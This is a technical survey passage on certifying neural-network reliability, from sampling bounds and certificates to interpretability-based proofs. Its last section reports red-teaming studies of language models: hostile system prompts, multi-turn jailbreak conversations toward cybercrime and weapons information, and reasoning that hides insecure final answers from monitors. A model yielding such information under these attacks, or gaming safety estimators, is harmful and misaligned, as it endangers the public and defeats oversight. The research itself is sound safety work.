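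For some designs, engineers can use the scenario approach, which *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) surveys. They optimise the design so that it passes on every sampled case, and a theorem bounds how often it will fail on unseen cases. The more quantities they adjust, the more samples they need.

Sampling can also show where a network is safe. Marzari and colleagues draw 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all of them pass, the method labels the box safe. If some pass and some fail, it halves the box, as their exact method does. Up to 0.5% of each "safe" box may still be unsafe. For one box, about 1,400 samples would be enough to establish that limit with 99.9% confidence. A map of 10,000 boxes needs more samples per box because any of the labels could be wrong, but about 3,250 are enough for the same confidence in the whole map, since the number needed per box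 grows only with the logarithm of the number of boxes.

In a test on property 2 of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the method labelled 97.5% of the region safe for one network in 27 seconds, using 2,462 boxes. Plain sampling of a million inputs took 0.6 seconds and estimated the safe share at 99.25%, but it could not show where the safe inputs are. For another network, the method labelled the entire region safe, and a conventional verifier confirmed this.

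### A vote among noisy copies

Sampling can even support a claim about every input in a small region if engineers are willing to change the classifier. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) trace this technique, called randomised smoothing, to work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the original network on the noisy copies and returns the most common label.

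Suppose that noisy copies of an image x get the label "car" with probability p, and that p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns "car" for every image whose straight-line distance from x is less than

radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Given an upper bound q on the probability of the second most common label, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which equals σΦ⁻¹(p) when q = 1 − p.

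The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of labels. Moving x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The share of copies labelled "car" falls fastest if a flat boundary separates the images labelled "car" from all others and x moves straight towards it. If a share p of the cloud lies on the "car" side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. When x reaches the boundary, half the cloud is on each side and "car" no longer has a majority. Under any other arrangement, x must move at least as far before "car" loses its majority.

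Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so a lower bound is estimated by sampling. If σ = 0.5 and all of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "car", then by the zero-failure bound, p is at least 0.9993 with confidence 0.999, and the radius is 1.6. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about 2.2.

This guarantee covers every image in the ball, including any that an attacker would choose. The only chance of error comes from an unlucky sample. Like the Lipschitz networks described earlier, a smoothed classifier can certify each image as it arrives, and the method works for any network design. But it needs thousands of runs per image instead of one. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so the original network may still fail inside the ball. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides detail that the network needs.

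### Conformal methods

Another difficulty is that the chance of an error can grow with the number of outputs certified. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as lung or background, and a 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels. If the certificate for each pixel has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 26%.

Hashemi and colleagues, several of whom develop the NNV verifier, use conformal inference, which can bound the whole output with a single score per test:

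1. Draw m random perturbations of the image from the allowed set, and give each a score for how far it moves the network's output from a prediction.
2. Sort the scores and take the ℓ-th smallest as a threshold.
3. Conclude that the score of a new perturbation, drawn in the same way, will be within the threshold with probability at least ℓ/(m + 1).

That probability averages over every set of samples the test might have drawn. A guarantee for one particular set needs a separate confidence level. With m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999, a new perturbation stays within the threshold with probability 0.999, at confidence 0.997. The threshold is too low for this only if at most one of the 8,000 samples fell among the worst 0.1% of perturbations. We would expect eight to fall there, and the chance of one or fewer is about 0.3%.

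The threshold gives a range for each of the network's scores, and a pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score for its label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label. With hundreds of thousands of scores, these ranges can be too wide to be useful. Hashemi and colleagues tighten them by recording the outputs for 4,000 further perturbations and moving each new output to the nearest point in the smallest convex shape that contains the recorded ones. Conformal inference then has to cover only the distance moved, which is usually much smaller than the output. To limit computation, they first compress the outputs to fewer dimensions. On three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, the method took 6 to 18 minutes on average. A simpler version handled a network with 66 million parameters in 3.5 minutes, with a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.999.

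Unlike randomised smoothing, the conformal method leaves open whether some allowed perturbation changes the labels, so its guarantee can hold even when a counterexample exists. In the yearly neural network verification competition, "verified" would be the wrong answer in that case, because a specification there covers every input. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV's 2025 entry included a conformal method.

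### Failures that add up over time

A small failure rate for one decision can become a large one over many. If a controller fails with probability p at each step, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is at most Tp. If the steps are independent, it is exactly

1 − (1 − p)^T

For p = 0.0001 and T = 10,000, the upper bound Tp on the probability of failure during the run is 1, which is uninformative, and the formula for independent steps gives about 63%. At ten decisions a second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. To keep the probability of failure during the run below 0.001 using the bound Tp, engineers would need p to be at most one in ten million, and showing that with confidence 0.999 takes about 69 million tests without a failure. Those tests would also have to use the states that the controller actually reaches, which may be quite different late in a run.

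Engineers can avoid the multiplication by treating a whole run as one test. The zero-failure bound then limits the probability that a run contains any failure, however many steps it has. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (Xie, Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) does this for a neural controller of a simulated chemical reactor. The aim was to show, with 99.9999% confidence, that a run has at most a 0.0001 probability of breaking the temperature and concentration limits, and at most the same probability of violating a stability condition. This required 145,087 runs, which matches ln(2/δ)/ε, the zero-failure bound with ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.000001 split between the two properties.

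In 150,000 simulated runs of 80 half-hour steps, with random starting conditions and sensor noise, neither property was violated. These simulations bound the failure probability of a whole run at 0.0001. Establishing that same bound for each step instead would have given a bound of 0.008 for the run, 80 times as high. The guarantee covers only 40 hours, and extending it to a year would require simulating year-long runs.

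Conformal inference can also be applied to whole runs. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) gives each test run a score and uses the sorted scores to bound the score of a new run. With 99 test runs, the new score is at or below the 95th smallest score with probability at least 95%.

### Certificates for random systems

A supermartingale certificate removes the time limit. It is the probabilistic counterpart of a barrier certificate, for systems that random disturbances such as wind push around. The certificate is a function V of the state that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

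- V is at most 1 at every allowed starting state.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches its target or an unsafe state, V falls on average at every step.

The chance of reaching an unsafe state before the target is then at most 1/β. To see why, call that chance q and stop each run when it reaches the target or an unsafe state. V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so its average at the end is at most 1. The runs that end in an unsafe state alone contribute at least qβ to that average, so qβ ≤ 1.

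For example, suppose a system starts 5 units from its target. Each step takes it one unit closer with probability 0.7 and one unit further away with probability 0.3, and it fails if it gets 15 units away. At distance k, let V = 2^(k−5), which is 1 at the start and 1,024 at the point of failure. Each step halves V with probability 0.7 and doubles it with probability 0.3, so on average a step multiplies V by 0.35 + 0.6 = 0.95. The system therefore fails with probability at most 1/1,024, however long it runs. The exact probability is about 0.0002.

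High reliability is hard to certify because V must rise steeply. For a success probability of 99.9999%, it must rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. Verifiers typically check V at grid points and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the space between them, so a steep function needs an extremely fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. The paper combines this with tighter Lipschitz bounds to verify specifications at 99.9999%.

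Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, trained a controller and its certificate together to take a simulated XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, from near-hover to forward flight. The model has three state variables and random disturbances. As in the work of Shi and colleagues, training lowered bounds on the violations over boxes of states until no violations remained. The result, after 23 hours and 167,411 boxes, was a proof that the simulated aircraft completes the manoeuvre safely with probability at least 0.95. Every simulated run succeeded, so the true probability is likely much higher.

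The proof covers all time, but its cost still grows quickly with the number of state variables. In a separate series of tests with a fixed type of system, Kong and colleagues took 14 seconds with two variables and 32 hours with five. They therefore also tried checking the conditions on V at random states, using the scenario approach. If d is the number of weights that they adjust in the last layer of the certificate network, the number of samples must be at least

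2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε

With a million samples, this took 94 seconds for ten state variables and gave a nominal success probability of 0.999994. But the conditions on V are guaranteed to hold only in all but about 0.013% of states. The success probability is therefore not proven, because the argument for the bound 1/β fails if V rises on average in the remaining states.

Most earlier certificates of this kind apply only to infinite time horizons. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) also covers finite horizons and lets V change from one time step to the next.

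### Rare failures and chosen inputs

A run of n tests without a failure gives little information about failures much rarer than one in n. Engineers would need 6.9 billion tests without a failure to show, with confidence 0.999, that the failure rate is below one in a billion. In Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu study, the backward search found a high-speed collision of a kind that never occurred in 150 million random encounters. It follows, with the same confidence, that fewer than one random encounter in 20 million ends in that kind of collision. The two results are consistent, and which one matters more depends on how many encounters the fleet will have.

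Engineers can concentrate their tests on the conditions where they expect failures. Suppose a drone meets a violent gust on one flight in 10,000. If 10,000 simulated flights all include such a gust and all succeed, the failure rate in gusts is at most 0.0007, so gusts cause at most 7 failures per 100 million flights. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million flights to establish the same bound. The calculation relies on the assumed frequency of gusts and does not cover failures in calm air.

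Adaptive sampling uses early results to choose later tests. One version, called splitting, restarts the simulation from the states that came closest to failure. If one run in ten reaches a first danger level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for six levels, the estimated failure rate is one in a million. Each stage needs only enough runs to estimate a probability of a tenth. Splitting can miss failures that are not preceded by near misses, and it usually gives an estimate rather than a strict bound.

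A bound on the failure rate under D is almost worthless by itself against an attacker, who needs to find only one bad input and can then send it every time. The smallest set of near-copies described earlier contains about 10^1465 images, so a failure rate of 0.0007 under uniform sampling would still allow about 7 × 10^1461 bad ones. Randomised smoothing gives better protection, as long as the attacker stays within the certified radius and the system draws fresh noise after the image arrives.

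### When deployment differs from the tests

Even without an attacker, the inputs in deployment may not follow D. If no event is more than K times as likely in deployment as it was in testing, the failure rate is at most K times the original bound. Suppose night driving made up 1% of the tests but makes up 30% of deployment, and conditions are otherwise the same. Then K = 30, and a bound of 0.0007 becomes 0.021. If the tests included no night driving, no finite K exists, and this method gives no bound on the failure rate in deployment.

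Another measure of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Adding this distance to the original bound gives a valid bound for deployment. A distance of 0.01 raises a bound of 0.0007 to 0.0107, about 15 times as high. Neither rule helps unless engineers can justify a limit on the change, and they usually have to set that limit before they have seen much deployment data.

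Supermartingale certificates have the same weakness, because they require V to fall on average under a particular model of the disturbances. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks this condition while the system runs. Since V only has to fall on average, a single rise does not show that the certificate is invalid. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence through a series of imaginary bets that V will fall by less than the certificate requires. It starts with a wealth of 1 and raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. If the certificate is still valid, this wealth cannot grow on average, and the argument that gave 1/β shows that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/20.

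The monitor limits false alarms but can miss real changes. In one test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller's commands by 20%, and three versions of the monitor each detected the change in all 50 runs, after a median of roughly 1,300 to 2,300 observations. When they weakened the commands by only 5%, each version raised an alarm in at most 19 of the 50 runs, although the condition was violated at every step. In a model of a heated building that lost 8% more heat than expected, the version that compares each state with similar past states detected every violation, while the other two detected none. Even a correct alarm may come after the system has failed, and it does not show which parts of the old guarantee still hold. *VeRecycle* (2025) reclaims the guarantees that still hold from an existing certificate after the system has changed.

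## Can understanding how a network works make a broad proof shorter?

The verifiers described so far work from a network's weights and split the problem wherever their bounds are too loose, without using any insight into how the network reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights what procedure the network has learned. Someone who knows the procedure might be able to cover many inputs with one argument. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by writing 102 kinds of proof about the same networks and measuring each proof's length and how much it established.

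### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of them. The networks are very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and contain no ReLUs.

Each proof gives a lower bound b on a network's accuracy over the whole input space:

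(number of sequences answered correctly)/64⁴ ≥ b

This claim allows for some wrong answers, but unlike a bound from random tests, it cannot be false because of an unlucky sample. A proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for any weights, a certain calculation on them never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. The record is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

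A transformer divides its attention among the numbers in the sequence, in shares that add up to 1. Each number contributes a score for every possible answer, and the network averages these scores, weighted by the shares. It then adds the direct path, a contribution that depends only on the last number, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and confirmed that the others work the same way. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention on it by about 3.4, and almost every number contributes most to its own score. In the sequence 10, 12, 9, 11, for example, 12 gets about 71% of the attention and 11 gets 21%, so the network mostly copies the 12. The direct path and the order of the numbers make little difference.

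### From every input to groups of inputs

The longest proof uses none of this and runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces an average. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, the largest number is 50, and the network's output is read at the position of the last number, 30. The other two numbers, 12 and 7, can only move the average away from the right answer, and having both moves it no further than having the worse one in both positions. Gross and colleagues therefore proved that the network is right on this sequence if it is right on simpler ones such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. These simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers, so the proof covers at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of numbers. For each combination, the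 proof uses the least favourable order.

An even shorter proof has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Because attention rises steeply with a number's size, a number well below the largest has little influence, and the proof can assume the worst about all such numbers at once. It counts a sequence as wrong if another number comes too close to the largest. In the network studied most closely, this rule alone counted about 6.9% of sequences as wrong.

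These shorter proofs also have to bound sums without checking every combination of their terms, which loosens the bound in the same way as adding two ranges in interval arithmetic. If one term depends mainly on a quantity that both terms share, the proof can remove most of this looseness by moving that term's average for each value of the quantity into the other term before minimising. This step raised the certified accuracy from 35% to 70%.

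In the table, v is the number of possible values (64), k is the length of the sequence (4), and d is the size of the network's internal representation (32). The complexity formulas leave out constant factors. Accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, with standard deviations.

| Proof | Cost formula | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2^47 | 99.92% ± 0.15 | 2^30 |
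| Combinations of three numbers | v³k² | 2^25 | 95.3% ± 0.9 | 2^14 |
| Combinations of two numbers | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 70.2% ± 3.3 | 2^13 |
| As above, with attention simplified | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 67.5% ± 3.5 | 2^12 |
| As above, with the direct path simplified too | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 61.0% ± 6.0 | 2^13 |
| Attention simplified further, direct path exact | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 31.6% ± 3.7 | 2^12 |
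| Attention simplified further, direct path simplified | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 28.3% ± 3.6 | 2^13 |

The first use of structure makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The next makes it another 16 times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The remaining simplifications hardly reduce the number of operations, because they all still multiply out the matrices that copy a number to the output. That takes v²d operations, and Gross and colleagues found no way to avoid this step.

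The saving grows with the size of the input space. For sequences of 20 numbers, running all 2^120 possible inputs would take about 2^148 operations. The proof based on three numbers takes 2^29 operations and certifies an average accuracy of 88.4%. The networks' true accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%.

These counts exclude the work of finding the proof, which required people to reverse-engineer the network and devise the theorems. It also required a search for how close a second number may come to the largest. At least in its simplest form, that search took longer than running the network on every sequence, although a finished proof only has to store and check the results. Gross and colleagues also left the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic to future work.

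Testing a random sample of 10,000 sequences would give a tighter figure for accuracy with far less effort, but with a small chance of error. The compact proof also bounds the accuracy within each group of sequences, so it can give a bound for any other distribution of inputs. That bound will be poor if most sequences in the new distribution fall into groups that the proof counts as wrong.

### Measuring how much is understood

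Gross and colleagues defined unexplained dimensionality to compare how much understanding of the network different proofs use. It is the number of values someone would still have to read off from the network if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure were true. Running every sequence assumes nothing, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 2^24 sequences, or 2^30 values. The proof based on three numbers breaks the network into a few tables, such as the attention from each number to every other number. A table like this has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and about 2^14 values remain in total.

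Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, a correlation that Gross and colleagues call suggestive. Much of this correlation comes from the huge gap between the proof that runs every sequence and all the others. Among the last five proofs in the table, the number of operations and the number of unexplained dimensions each vary by only a factor of two, and they don't rise and fall together.

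Applying one kind of proof to different networks gives better evidence. Several proofs assume that each entry in the attention table is the product of one value for its row and one for its column. Networks closer to this form tended to have higher certified accuracy without needing longer proofs. For one group of proofs, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the accuracy bound. A poor bound can therefore show that even a plausible explanation leaves something out.

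### Small errors without structure

The attention table is the product of four matrices. Its main component is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the table is nearly equal to that component alone. The remainder looks like random noise, but a proof still has to bound it.

In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this noise changes the attention scores within a row by at most 1.85. The score rises by about 7 when an input number increases by 1, so the noise is equivalent to an error of about a quarter in one of the input numbers. But they had to multiply out the four matrices to find the 1.85 limit, and a shorter proof is meant to avoid that work.

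| How the noise is bounded | Bound on the difference | Equivalent error in an input number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part of the product | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Go through the matrices one at a time, row by row | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

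With the last bound, the proof couldn't even rule out that the network confuses 0 with 63. The proofs in the first table that simplify attention further use the bound of 97 and certify only about 30%.

A worst-case bound is loose because it can't assume that errors partly cancel. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total is typically about 10 in size, but the bound has to allow for 100. The gap widens when errors pass through several matrices, because each bound multiplies the last. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle to compact proofs. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors partly cancel, in which case understanding the network better wouldn't help.

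### Other tasks and larger models

Yip and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Another follow-up, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), by Gross and three colleagues, concerns group composition. In this task, a network takes two operations, such as two ways of shuffling five cards, and must output the single operation that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

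Group composition was a useful test because researchers disagreed about how networks do it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount that two teams had published explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Researchers can compare such explanations by turning each into a compact proof and checking what it certifies. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), in the follow-up a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

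That 2026 paper tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand, and applies the idea to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all layers of the model with one short list of active features. A proof could follow these features from layer to layer. If the description of one layer is off by at most ε, the error in the next is at most

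Kε + new error

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the step between them. If K is 2 and each step adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten steps is about 10, a thousand times the error of a single step.

Much of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron, while the proof tracks only the strongest one. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies on average 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the crosscoder's description of the model. The resulting bounds are informative within single layers but still vacuous for the whole model, meaning that they establish nothing useful about its performance. The crosscoder also describes the last layer much less accurately than the first. Even a successful proof of this kind would be narrower than the one for the largest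 of four numbers, because it would bound the model's average error on a fixed set of texts rather than on all possible texts.

### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that structureless errors may call for a weaker kind of guarantee, which describes the typical case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, pursues this through heuristic arguments. In a heuristic argument, researchers estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent unless they know of a reason for a link. For the 100 random errors, this would give a typical total of 10. If the estimate is wrong, the researchers look for the structure that explains the discrepancy and add it to the argument.

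The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes a few million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18.

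The Center's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that given a suitable explanation of the network, an estimate based on structure can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation may be as long as the network, and no person needs to understand it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, confirmed this for networks with random weights, many neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers. The task is to find the average output when the inputs follow a normal distribution. Their method resembles bound propagation, but it carries statistics through the network instead of bounds. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum inside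 is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Interval arithmetic can't give an upper bound on this output, because normally distributed inputs have no upper limit.

In later layers, the values are correlated and no longer exactly follow a normal distribution. The method therefore also tracks covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from normal. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

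For a network with n neurons per layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLUs, but experiments with ReLU networks gave similar results. With 256 neurons per layer, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

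They also tested it on rare events, by estimating how often an output exceeds a high threshold. With enough computing for about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. The structural estimate had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities around two in a million, and it remained better than all the alternatives they tried down to almost two in 100 million. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms.

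### What kind of assurance an estimate gives

An estimate of two in a million is not an upper bound on the true probability, and it has no confidence level like the one that comes with random tests. The theorem guarantees only that the squared error is small on average over networks with random weights. So at most 1% of such networks can have an error more than ten times the root-mean-square error, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

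Trained networks lack even this average guarantee. Training gives the weights structure that can break the assumption of independence, and researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have only partial results for a network with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer writes that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use such structure. He also accepts that an estimate can be very poor if its assumptions are false.

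In the worst case, it may be impossible to find a network's structure after training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would reveal no more than testing the network. The Center therefore plans to build the explanation during training, as the structure forms. A discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further difficulty that the explanation, which has limited room, would have to include a dangerous tendency that doesn't affect the model's ordinary performance while leaving out countless other details that don't affect it either. A researcher at the Center replied that most of the open questions have much clearer answers in 2026 than they did a year earlier.

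The eventual aim is to train models to lower their estimated probability of catastrophe. Such training could also lower the estimate by making its assumptions false, without making catastrophes any rarer, so the estimator would have to stay accurate as models are trained against it. Sampling can expose large errors in estimates for common events, but not for the rare failures the method is meant for. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues established the true averages with about 17 billion samples, which is practical for a network with 256 neurons per layer but not for a large language model.

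## How much can be certified for language models and AI agents?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply ends. The same prompt can therefore produce many replies, so even a guarantee about one prompt is usually a statement about probability.

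Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the TinyImageNet classifier in the 2025 verification competition. An AI agent, which uses a language model to take actions such as running programs or sending emails, may take hundreds of actions in a row. There is also no formal definition of a harmless reply that a verifier could check.

### Small changes to a sentence

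A language network turns each word into a vector, so a verifier can let that vector vary within a small ball, much as it lets pixels vary. But text is discrete, and the ball may not contain any other word's vector. *S-GBT* (2026) uses a more natural definition of robustness. Each word has a list of synonyms, and the classifier must give the same label for every combination of substitutions. With eight synonyms for each word, a 20-word sentence has 9^20 (about 10^19) versions.

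A verifier can cover all of them by drawing a box around the vectors of each word and its synonyms, although the box also contains points that represent no word. Xie and Alanwar tried this on their film-review models, and it certified no reviews for the ones with ordinary training. Attacks changed the label of about half the reviews, so the true share of robust reviews could be anywhere from zero to about half.

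Most language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than ReLU networks because attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. The two standard linear upper bounds on qk are A = q − k + 1 and B = k − q + 1. Each reaches 3 at one corner of the square, where the true product is −1. Taking the lower of the two at every point would be tighter, but the result isn't linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write this minimum as

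min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B)

and then replace the ReLU with a line of slope α, as α-CROWN does. This gives (1 − α)A + αB, which is a valid bound for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 it equals 1 everywhere, the true maximum of qk. Their tool, BuFFeT, tunes each α by gradient.

BuFFeT was tested on ten review classifiers with up to six layers. On the six-layer networks, it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. The average time per film-review problem rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. Each proof covers a change to one word in one sentence, for a single classification. The proof uses a ball around the word's vector, which the paper acknowledges may contain few meaningful words.

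### Bounding the replies to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a language model's reply to a given prompt obeys a rule. The rule can be anything a deterministic program can check. The method is a form of branch and bound in which each case is the beginning of a reply.

Suppose the rule forbids giving out email addresses from a leaked list. The model starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.7, with "jane" with probability 0.2 and with something else with probability 0.1. BEAVER always continues from the most likely beginning. If the reply ends after "Sorry" with probability 0.9, this rule-abiding reply has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If "jane" leads to a leaked address with probability 0.8, this rule-breaking reply has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The search hasn't checked the replies that make up the remaining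 0.21, so the model obeys the rule with a probability between 0.63 and 0.84. More computation narrows the range, but the bounds are valid whenever the search stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with a hostile system prompt (instructions that precede the user's request). They called a prompt risky if the model's probability of following the rule was below 0.9, and safe otherwise.

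| Model | Toxic text: risky | Safe | Undecided | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

The threshold makes risk easier to prove than safety. To prove a prompt risky, BEAVER has to find bad replies whose probabilities total just over 0.1, but to prove it safe, it has to find good replies that total 0.9. Even a "safe" prompt may produce a bad reply one time in ten. Each prompt took about two minutes. A simpler verifier, which sampled whole replies and added up their probabilities, proved far fewer toxicity prompts risky with the same budget.

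The size of the model matters less here than the length of the reply, because BEAVER runs the model without analysing its weights. Suppose a model always has two equally likely next tokens. After ten tokens there are 1,024 possible beginnings, each with a probability just under 0.001, the threshold at which BEAVER stopped in these two tasks. By then it would have run the model 1,023 times, and if none of those beginnings settled whether the rule holds, its bounds would still be 0 and 1. Real models are more predictable, but Wadhwa and colleagues still capped replies at 32 tokens, or about 25 words.

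A lower bound on the probability of harm is possible even when harmful replies are too rare to find by random sampling. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compare the model's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless replies. They then shift the activity toward the harmful examples to find more harmful replies, and add up the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to them. If they find 20 replies with a probability of one in a million each, the lower bound is 20 in a million, and random sampling would need about 50,000 replies to see one of them. The bound is valid even if the shift is badly chosen, because any set of distinct harmful replies gives a lower bound. But the method can't show that a model is safe, because it gives no upper limit on the probability of the harmful replies it misses.

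Both methods need the model's exact token probabilities, so an outsider can use them only on models with public weights. They also depend on the program that judges the replies. In the toxicity test, BEAVER's bounds rely on scores from a classifier called Detoxify, so an insult that Detoxify misses counts as a good reply even if the calculation is exact.

### Families of prompts and conversations

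To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a large family and used the Clopper–Pearson bound to generalise from the sample. The family paired each request with 100 to 200 hostile system prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email test's family make each model leak an address with probability above 0.1. The bounds for individual prompts involve no sampling, so the 5% chance of error comes only from the choice of prompts. The result applies only to that mixture of prompts, and real users may send a very different one.

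Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds another source of variation. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts and bounded the answers that could follow each one. In the coding test, even when the reasoning contained a secure draft, the final answer was provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss these failures.

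Conversations are harder to cover, because a user can approach a forbidden subject through a series of innocent questions. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions around each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime. They linked questions with similar meanings, so that a random path along the links resembles a natural conversation. Five questions chosen from 100 without repeats can form about nine billion sequences. For each goal, the researchers sampled 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply gave away the dangerous information.

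In the cybercrime tests, the median 95% interval was 72–94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3–21% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the questions came in random order and some included a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training). Claude Sonnet 4's interval rose to 20–47% when the questions instead followed a path that ended close to the harmful goal. So a model's certified risk depends heavily on which conversations the testers choose to sample. The intervals are wide because each is based on only 50 conversations. Even if none of them is harmful, the interval reaches 7%.

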